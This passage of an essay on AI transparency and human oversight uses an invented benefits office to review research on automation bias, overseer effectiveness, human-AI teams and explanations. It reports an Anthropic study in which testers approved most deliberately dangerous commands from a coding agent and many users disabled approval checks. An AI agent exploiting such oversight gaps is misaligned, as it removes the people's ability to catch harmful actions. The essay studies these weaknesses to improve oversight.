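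The thesis draws on philosophy, law and other people's research, and doesn't measure how many users disclosure helps. Votta considers transparency necessary for accountability, and recognises that the Act gives people more than information, including a choice over recommender systems and ways to contest the removal of their posts. She therefore argues against relying on disclosure alone, which she fears would make the platforms' power look legitimate without reducing it.

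Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* sets out ten limits of transparency and questions the common assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. The claimant, for instance, could do little even with the software's complete code and error records.

A tenants' association with a lawyer and a statistician could do much more with the same material. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Strandburg (2019) likewise observed in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* that the debate had focused mainly on explanations for the people a decision concerns. An office that acted on this would send the claimant a short letter and give its error records to someone able to analyse them.

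### Tests, audits and appeals in the benefits office

None of these writers proposes a full set of guarantees for a benefits office, but their ideas complement each other. London proposes testing a system for each use and auditing it repeatedly. Votta's complaint about platforms' opaque grievance procedures suggests that the appeals process should be transparent.

Suppose the office tests the software by asking experienced assessors to decide 10,000 past claims carefully, without seeing the software's recommendations. The software recommends refusing 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and paying 9,000, 100 of them wrongly, so it is right 97 per cent of the time. If caseworkers alone are right 94 per cent of the time, the software halves the errors. This gives the claimant a better chance of a correct decision, which an explanation would not. But if the office wrongly refuses her claim, the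 test gives her no way to get the decision corrected.

An independent auditor could then review 400 refusals a year by hand. If 20 per cent of all refusals are wrong, a random sample of that size will usually give a figure between 16 and 24 per cent. The auditor might notice that many of the errors involve repaid loans and make the office reopen every similar case. The claimant would get her money without having to appeal, and so would families who had never thought of appealing. But the money might arrive months after her landlord had evicted her. Auditors can also look for discrimination by comparing results between groups. This requires no explanation of the model, as the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in work that Buijsman discusses.

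An appeal is faster if the claimant can reach someone who has time to read her file and the power to order payment that day. Without that power, the official can only send her complaint back to the office that refused her. An appeal gives her a decision on her own case, but she has to request it. If only one in ten of the 200 wrongly refused families appealed, the other 180 would still go without payment. The office could avoid this by reviewing all 1,000 refusals without waiting for appeals. At fifteen minutes each, that would take 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of one person's time.

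### What an average leaves out

Evidence of reliability is most useful to the claimant when it comes with the reason for her refusal. The software's 97 per cent accuracy is a poor guide to whether that refusal was right, since 200 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. Suppose that 100 refusals depended on a single transfer from a private person, as hers did, and that 70 of those were wrong. Her refusal would then probably be wrong. But she or her adviser can find the figure that applies to her only if they know that a transfer from her brother caused the refusal.

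Defenders of reliability can reply that every fair procedure makes some mistakes. Buijsman connects their view with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because the court followed that procedure. But the comparison helps the claimant more than the office, because a defendant learns the charge, hears the evidence and can answer it. Many people would call a trial without these things unjust even if it convicted the right people.

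Buijsman also objects that a system's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the answers of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time scored 53.9 per cent, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. The office should therefore test caseworkers and software together. Buijsman accepts that concern for outcomes would give no reason to reject an opaque system that led to better final decisions.

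### Why an appeal needs grounds

A claimant can correct a wrong figure if the office shows her its data, but Buijsman points out that she may accept the data and dispute the reasoning. For example, she may agree that 900 euros reached her account but dispute that it was income. If the office's letter states only that she earned too much, she might send in payslips the office already has and lose the appeal.

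One reply is that the woman appealing shouldn't need grounds at all. The appeals officer could ignore the recommendation, read the file from the beginning and ask about anything unclear. This would work for her, but once the officer asks about the 900 euros, she has much of the explanation she needed. She gets it from someone who has read the file, without anyone having to examine the software.

Such a review also replaces a tested process with an untested one. If officers are less accurate than the software, they may overturn correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Officers do have an advantage, because appellants can bring evidence the software never had, such as a message from a brother. Still, anyone who asks for proof that the software is reliable should ask for the same proof for appeals.

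Other researchers propose letting people contest the rule itself. The claimant might suggest that a transfer from a relative shouldn't count as income if it matches an earlier payment to that relative, and the office could test this on past claims. Buijsman thinks such challenges are difficult with an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly which cases its current rule covers. The office would also have to tell her that transfers were the issue before she could suggest anything useful.

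His own solution is to require an explanation of the decision but let the software remain opaque. People should give AI a role that lets them explain the decision without it, rather than one that leaves them merely checking its answers. The benefits software could list deposits to ask about and stop recommending refusals. The caseworker would phone the claimant, hear about the loan and write down his own reasons. Karlan and Kugelberg could welcome this arrangement as good practice without calling it a right. But a short-staffed office could then abandon it, and the next claimant would have no legal claim to a phone call or a reason.

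## Whether human overseers catch a system's mistakes

A caseworker who only checks the software's recommendations may never think to phone the claimant about her 900 euros, a call that would probably reveal the loan. People who want a human to have the final say expect that person to catch the software's mistakes, while their opponents expect the person to approve most of them and make a few new ones. Researchers have tested both expectations, though often with older software than offices use now.

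### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: She can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: She knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
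- Self-control: She can decide on any action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: She wants to do the job properly.

The caseworker in the benefits office could fail to meet any of these conditions. He would have no causal power if refusal letters went out at noon whether or not he had opened the files, because his override button would do nothing. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a pseudo-option. He lacks epistemic access if his screen shows a risk score without the deposit it is based on, or if he has no time to look. His self-control may fail late in the day, after 150 files that needed no change, because some monitoring is too dull for a normal person to stay focused on. His intentions may stop fitting the role if the office rewards him for the number of files he closes, or if he has to justify every override in writing, since he might then let a doubtful refusal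 through to avoid the report.

Oversight fails if even one condition is unmet. A rested, honest and well-informed caseworker still can't help a claimant if the override button does nothing. On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer who lacks one of them therefore isn't to blame for what he misses, although people may blame him anyway, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

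Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough for a given job. An office could therefore give its caseworker a working button, complete files and regular breaks and still not know how many errors he catches.

### Task and oversight layers

No single overseer has to catch every kind of error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Each layer includes the surrounding organisation, with its rules, staffing and available time.

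In the hospital example, an AI tool checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the images and decides what to do. This is all part of the task layer. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance over time, and a second program flags possible misdiagnoses. One person can work in both layers. A radiologist is in the task layer when she reads a scan with the tool's help, and in the oversight layer when she rejects its result and reports the problem.

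Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further into at least three kinds. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single result before it does harm, as when the radiologist changes the AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone studies many results and changes the tool or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to insist that the model be retrained. If the tool tended to miss small bleeds in patients over 80, one radiologist might correct a single case without knowing that her colleagues had corrected four more that month. The safety officer could see all five, and the hospital could stop using the tool for that age group.

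Oversight can succeed in three increasingly demanding ways:

- Handover: A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For instance, the tool can't read a blurred scan, so the radiologist reads it alone.
- Error detection: She notices that a result is wrong, even if the tool gave it with confidence, and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: She corrects wrong results and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where she and the tool do better together than either would alone.

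The claimant's case needed a person to notice the error. The software registered no uncertainty about her brother's deposit, so nothing triggered a handover of the file to a human.

To detect an error, the radiologist must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. An older scan might show that a bright spot has been there for years, but it won't help if it is stored in another hospital's system. Once she knows the tool is wrong, she also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and a way to do so while the patient waits.

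Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it catch more errors.

### When an overseer adds errors

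An overseer who catches many of a system's errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which leaves 30, but also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 right ones, which adds an average of 28.5 errors. The total rises from 50 to 58.5.

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the overseer catches more than he introduces. If the system's error rate is e, the share of errors he corrects is c, and the share of right decisions he overturns is f, then oversight helps when

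e × c > (1 − e) × f

If c is 40 per cent and f is 3 per cent, the two sides are equal when e is 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7 per cent. This overseer therefore improves results if the system errs 10 per cent of the time but worsens them if it errs 5 per cent of the time.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Caught | Introduced | Errors after oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29.4 | 41.4 |
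| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

The benefits office could use this to decide which files its caseworker should read. In the invented test of 10,000 past claims, the software wrongly recommended 200 of 1,000 refusals and 100 of 9,000 payments, a total of 300 errors. If the caseworker reviewed only the refusals, errors among them would fall from 200 to 144 (the last row), and the total would fall to 244. If he also reviewed the payments, he would correct 40 errors there but introduce 267, so errors among the payments would rise from 100 to 327 and the total would be 471.

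Some errors do more harm than others, so oversight can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors. Suppose a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment. If the 20 errors the overseer caught in the first example were all wrong refusals and the 28.5 he introduced were all wrong payments, he would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 28.5. If he caught wrong payments and introduced wrong refusals, he would prevent 20 units and cause 85.5. For oversight to be worthwhile in that example, the errors he catches must be at least 1.4 times as harmful as those he introduces, and more than that once the office counts his wages.

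The calculation assumes that every correction is right. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, but a radiologist could correctly reject the tool's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. The calculation also assumes that the overseer catches a fixed share of mistakes, though that share may well fall as a system improves.

### Automation bias and Green's critique

When software is nearly always right, the caseworker can reasonably turn his attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for several weeks, he may check even less. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called this learned carelessness, and Sterz and colleagues treat it as one way in which automation bias develops. The top row of the table may therefore overstate how many errors the overseer catches, because someone whose 1,000 files contain only 20 errors may no longer catch 40 per cent of them.

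Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. The caseworker makes an error of omission if he misses a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm. He makes an error of commission if he confirms the refusal of the claim even though the claimant's bank statement shows "loan repayment". The EU's AI Act mentions the bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Making caseworkers aware of the bias is sensible, but they still have only two minutes for each file.

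These problems are central to the best-known critique of oversight rules, Green (2021), which reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the policies are all based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence mostly contradicts.

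He thinks such policies are worse than useless, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. The benefits office could buy poor software, assign a caseworker to oversee it and tell critics that a person decides every claim. This part of the critique holds even if some overseers do well, because the office never had to check whether its own caseworker does.

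People can catch errors in real public services, at least when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners used a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. Green counts this case as an exception, and his review predates today's language models, which give overseers long written arguments to judge as well as scores.

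He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved. For the benefits office, the evidence might include how many errors its caseworkers catch and how many they introduce. Policy has not moved far in this direction. In May 2026, Spatola observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop was becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

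### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong sum because a single decision rarely reveals it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would catch it. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

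The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted who would work well or repay. A "generic" program could use gender and nationality, and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. A "fair" program had no access to gender or nationality.

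Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants had done well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair program, and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair program, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic program, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning didn't stop them. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

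The professionals often rejected the program's advice, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than the group without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. In terms of the earlier calculation, the professionals overturned many good recommendations, and the advice they accepted still pushed their choices towards the program's biases.

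Choosing a man over a woman in one pair could be reasonable, and only the totals would show a pattern. An individual recruiter is badly placed to see that pattern, so detecting it seems to be a job for what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Later interviews with thirteen professionals about their decisions also revealed a problem with intentions, as participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted more guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

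The 2023 experiment used simple predictive models, and its decisions did not affect real jobs or loans. Recruiters might find a fluent language model more persuasive than a row of plus and minus signs, or they might be more suspicious of it.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Many other experiments provide a broader test because they measured how well people, software and the two together performed the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, much as the caseworker does.

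Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of people working without it. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone (g = −0.23).

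The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the software, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the software outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the software's own (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design for three tasks, with software that was equally accurate in each. Vaccaro and colleagues give the results for two of them:

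| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the software alone made 27 errors per 100 pictures and the software and person together made 10, so people removed 17 more errors than they introduced. With the reviews, adding a person raised errors from 27 to 31 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. Overseers would then be more useful the better they could do the work themselves, so they would help least where an organisation bought software because people kept making mistakes.

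These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but the overall pattern has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of how the AI performed alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not that people improved on the AI, which is an overseer's purpose. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that have since been replaced. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, and people still make the final decision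 in the same way, losses like the one with hotel reviews may become more common.

People who think humans should have the final say can reasonably object that both analyses average overall performance, which can include speed or quality as well as accuracy, without separating the errors people catch from the errors they introduce. A doctor who slightly lowers a tool's average accuracy might still prevent the two or three mistakes that would have killed someone. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record which errors people catch and how much harm each would have done.

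### Approval fatigue

Anthropic tested whether people who approve its programming agent's actions would reject a dangerous one. Users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests, but that rate couldn't show whether they read them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent.

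Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people facing one request after another stop examining them. Part of the drop may instead reflect which testers got that far, because those who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

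Many ordinary users avoid requests for approval. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent had at some point turned off the checks or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Requiring approval for each action therefore gives these users little protection in practice.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. They might have been more careful with code they cared about. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Still, 13.6 per cent is so low that better motivation would have to make a very large difference before anyone could rely on this kind of approval.

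Even so, a poor reviewer may be better than none. Rejecting a harmless command usually delays a programmer by a few seconds, while approving the wrong one could delete a company's database. But in the benefits office, each payment the caseworker wrongly stops may leave a family unable to pay rent.

### What improves detection

Several changes seem to help overseers catch more errors, though most of the evidence comes from older systems. Sterz and colleagues report in a 2024 review that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they see some during training. A caseworker, for example, could practise on past claims in which the software mistook loans for wages. The caseworker would learn to look for the word "loan", but perhaps not to notice new errors in the next version of the software.

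Another problem is that a judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Making people think about a case on their own before they see the system's recommendation partly counters this effect, although they like the system less as a result. The office could ask the caseworker to judge claims this way, but it takes time, so the office would have to choose which claims he reads.

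In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. In some tasks this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. The drone experiment described earlier found no detectable benefit until a single option was left, so the method probably doesn't suit every job. It also can't help with an error like the claimant's if the software's only answer is refusal, because the software would then act on it without a person's review.

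Giving people and AI separate parts of the work also looks promising. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In their 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour performed better than those without, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the reason. The finding does fit Buijsman's suggestion that the benefits software should list deposits to ask about and leave the decision to the caseworker.

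Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or grades they thought were likely to be too generous. They asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. The workshops didn't measure whether any of this would help them find more errors, and experiments on explanations for overseers have had mixed results.

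An office can measure how well its own caseworkers catch mistakes without waiting for better studies. It could mix old claims with known answers into their files, as Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into each session, and tell them afterwards how they did. That would also give them the kind of feedback the recruiters and bankers asked for. Someone would have to play the claimant in case a caseworker phoned, because a test that discouraged phone calls would be worse than no test.

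The test would need to be fairly large. With 200 wrong recommendations, the office could usually estimate a catch rate of 40 per cent to within seven percentage points. But 200 right recommendations would be too few to estimate a false-override rate of 3 per cent well, because the result could easily fall anywhere between 1 and 6 per cent. For software that errs 5 per cent of the time, oversight stops helping when the false-override rate passes about 2 per cent. The office would need about 2,000 right recommendations to distinguish a rate of 3 per cent from one of 2 per cent. Including the 200 wrong recommendations, each of ten caseworkers would have to review 11 test files a week for twenty weeks.

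## How much explanation helps and how much gets in the way

The office could use the same test files to find out how much explanation its caseworkers need. Half of them might see only the deposit that led to each recommended refusal, while the others also saw six reasons for refusing. The office would first have to decide what counts as a better result, because an explanation can affect at least four things:

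- Understanding: The caseworker can say which facts led to the recommendation and what would have reversed it.
- Trust: He believes that the software is usually right.
- Correct decisions: He accepts right recommendations and rejects wrong ones.
- Ownership: He feels that the decision is his own.

An explanation can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. After reading six fluent reasons, the caseworker might understand the recommendation better, trust the software more, wrongly refuse the claimant and feel that the software had made the decision. Researchers often measure one or two of these outcomes and draw conclusions about the rest. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a shared workspace for people and AI, calls for measuring each outcome separately. It cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people gave higher ratings but performed no better.

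### Six to eight reasons and the sense of ownership

*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed explanations make people feel that a decision is less their own. The participants were 557 undergraduates, mostly business students, who took part for course credit. Each student read ten workplace scenarios, such as hiring an executive or choosing a supplier, each with an AI recommendation. For 279 students, the recommendation was a brief statement. The other 278 saw the same recommendation with six to eight bullet points explaining it. After each scenario, the students rated seven statements, such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision", from 1 to 5.

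Students rated their sense of autonomy at 3.84 on average with brief recommendations and 3.73 with detailed ones. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.19), which means a randomly chosen student from the brief group would report more autonomy than one from the detailed group about 55 per cent of the time. The true gap probably lies between about 0.02 and 0.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the effect could be tiny.

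Students also said how they would feel about hypothetical decisions, and an executive who has to defend a real appointment might answer differently. Margondai and colleagues report separate results for only six of the ten scenarios. The detailed group scored lower in all six, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, risk assessment and product development. A single scenario gives a noisier result than the average of several, so the four nonsignificant results are only weak evidence against the effect, but the four unreported scenarios are more of a concern.

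The subgroup results deserve much less confidence. Margondai and colleagues compared students by five personality traits, gender, age, year of study, experience with AI and attitude to AI, and also compared routine with complex decisions. With eleven comparisons, there would be roughly a two in five chance of at least one significant result even if none of these factors mattered. They report that men lost twice as much felt autonomy as women (0.137 points against 0.063), but the difference is well within the margin of error. They also suggest that experience protects people from this loss, because it vanished among students aged 23 to 25. But the loss was 0.142 points among the 35 students aged 26 or over, the largest for any age group. The most interesting result is that students who scored high on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity, felt slightly more autonomy with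 detailed explanations, while the others felt less. A new study designed to test this difference would be needed to show whether it is real.

At the end, the students answered general questions about working with AI, and the two groups hardly differed. Felt autonomy was 3.38 with detailed explanations and 3.37 with brief ones. Margondai and colleagues conclude that explanations make people feel less ownership of the decision at hand without changing their wider attitudes. That may be right, but answers to the later question varied so much that the comparison could easily have missed a gap of 0.11 points, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

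Even if the effect is real, it isn't clearly harmful. Software that supplies eight reasons has done more of the analysis, so a student who feels that the decision is less their own may be right. The experiment didn't measure whether students understood the recommendations or would have chosen well. Margondai and colleagues nevertheless use it to question general transparency rules. The EU's right to an explanation protects people affected by a decision, whereas the students in this experiment played the people making it.

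### A model of explanation as a drain on autonomy

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, turn the idea into a mathematical model. They compare a person's felt control to a battery that processing information drains. Felt control fluctuates randomly, but it also drifts up or down at a rate that depends on the amount of explanation, I:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

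μ₀ is the rate at which felt control grows when there is no explanation. Each unit of explanation lowers this rate by β, and γ makes the reduction grow faster as the amount of explanation increases. Felt control changes in proportion to its current level, so its expected level after time t is the starting level multiplied by e^(μ(I)t), where μ(I) is the growth rate when the amount of explanation is I.

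Suppose μ₀ is 0.06 and both β and γ are 0.01. At I = 2 the drift is 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0, so felt control stays level on average. At I = 3 the drift is 0.06 − 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.06, and after ten time units expected autonomy has fallen to e^(−0.6), or about 55 per cent, of its starting value.

| Amount of explanation (I) | Drift | Expected autonomy after ten time units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 182% |
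| 1 | 0.04 | 149% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.06 | 55% |
| 4 | −0.14 | 25% |

Margondai and Mouloua treat a time unit as about ten minutes, so these figures cover a 100-minute session. With their own values (μ₀ = 0.10, β = 0.05, γ = 0.01), the threshold is lower, at 1.53. They also add a boundary below which a person gives up on the AI, and assume that this boundary is lower for people with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind.

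In the model, a person who gets no explanation feels 82 per cent more in control after 100 minutes, as the top row of the table shows, and that feeling keeps growing without limit. This assumption is odd, because a caseworker who spent 100 minutes looking at unexplained refusals might well feel less in control. Because β and γ are always positive, explanations also can't increase anyone's felt control in the model, although the experiment suggested that they might for curious students.

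The model is a simulation, and Margondai and Mouloua haven't fitted it to data from people. They chose its values with earlier research in mind, then generated thousands of simulated users. These behaved as the equations predict, which shows that the program follows the equations. They say that a study with real participants is under way.

Their conclusion that a moderate amount of explanation is best also comes from an assumption, since they chose a formula in which decision quality rises and then falls. Some of the published numbers don't match the formulas either. With the values they give, decision quality should peak at about I = 3.5, but they report a peak at 2. At I = 3, their equation gives an expected autonomy of about 0.25 after ten time units, but their results table gives 0.67. The model is therefore not a reliable guide to how much explanation a designer should provide.

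### What Buçinca and colleagues tested

Margondai and Mouloua claim that performance follows an inverted U, improving with some explanation and worsening as too much overwhelms people. They cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as part of their evidence. That experiment could not have found such a curve because it didn't vary the amount of explanation. It didn't measure autonomy either. Participants rated the task as hardest when they had no AI at all, which is not what one would expect from the overload account.

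Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 people who were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In two versions of the task, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In three others, people had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. The researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think.

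On meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time. Those who were immediately shown the AI's suggestion and explanation found it 8 per cent of the time, and those using versions that forced them to think found it 27 per cent of the time. Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI's answer when it is wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all the meals, people did about as well with forcing (57 per cent correct) as without it (56 per cent), probably because they also rejected more of the AI's good suggestions.

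Margondai and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that explanations increase overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues discuss earlier studies that suggest this, but their own experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's suggestion, because every version of their task that included AI also included an explanation.

### Amounts of disclosure, visible models and the cost of checking

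Researchers studied how much to disclose well before language models were widely used. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 learners in an online course who had their essays graded by their peers. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. One group got a single sentence with their grade, a second also got an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the raw grades as well.

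Among learners who got a clearly lower grade than they had given themselves, trust averaged 3.02 out of 6 when they saw one sentence, 3.72 when they saw the explanation and 2.77 when they also saw the raw grades. This is the kind of curve Margondai and Mouloua had in mind, but it appeared only among the disappointed learners. The amount of disclosure had no overall effect, and the six groups averaged only 17 people each. The trust score also combined answers about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in fellow students, which may have changed separately. A fall in trust is not necessarily bad, because someone who can see her raw grades may have found a good reason to doubt the result.

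*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured understanding and decisions separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could see how the formula worked. The formula used either two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight.

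People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the price it would give a new apartment, so they understood it. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula. They also corrected a large mistake less. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, and people who saw the formula adjusted that price less than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout.

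Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often skip explanations because they sensibly weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by catching a mistake. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, it doesn't make checking any easier. For example, an AI that estimates the calories in a meal might list the calories in each ingredient as its explanation, but checking the list is about as hard as guessing the total.

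In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced it. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and people relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. The results suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't save people any work. Mazes suit this approach unusually well, though, because everything needed to check a route is on the screen, which isn't true of every decision.

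### Explanations by language models

Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation, and many products show a version of the model's reasoning before its answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing this reasoning affects people who know something the AI doesn't. In a preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and evaluated 40 job candidates. They judged each candidate on their own, saw a recommendation from one of Google's Gemini models, and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another a brief version, and a third a long one.

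For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both knew ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also got a rating for personality, which mattered more than education or experience. The experimenters told them the AI didn't have it. Participants then agreed with the AI's recommendation in 77.3 per cent of cases if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with long reasoning. Seeing the reasoning led them to side with the AI about four more times in every hundred decisions, although they knew it lacked the most important rating.

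The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge. Part of the difference may instead be because reasoning had slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, when trusting the AI was wise, which left those groups less room to improve. But the higher agreement with the AI is worrying in itself for the benefits office. A caseworker who has just heard about the loan on the phone has information the software lacks, and a well-written case for refusal might make him less willing to use that information.

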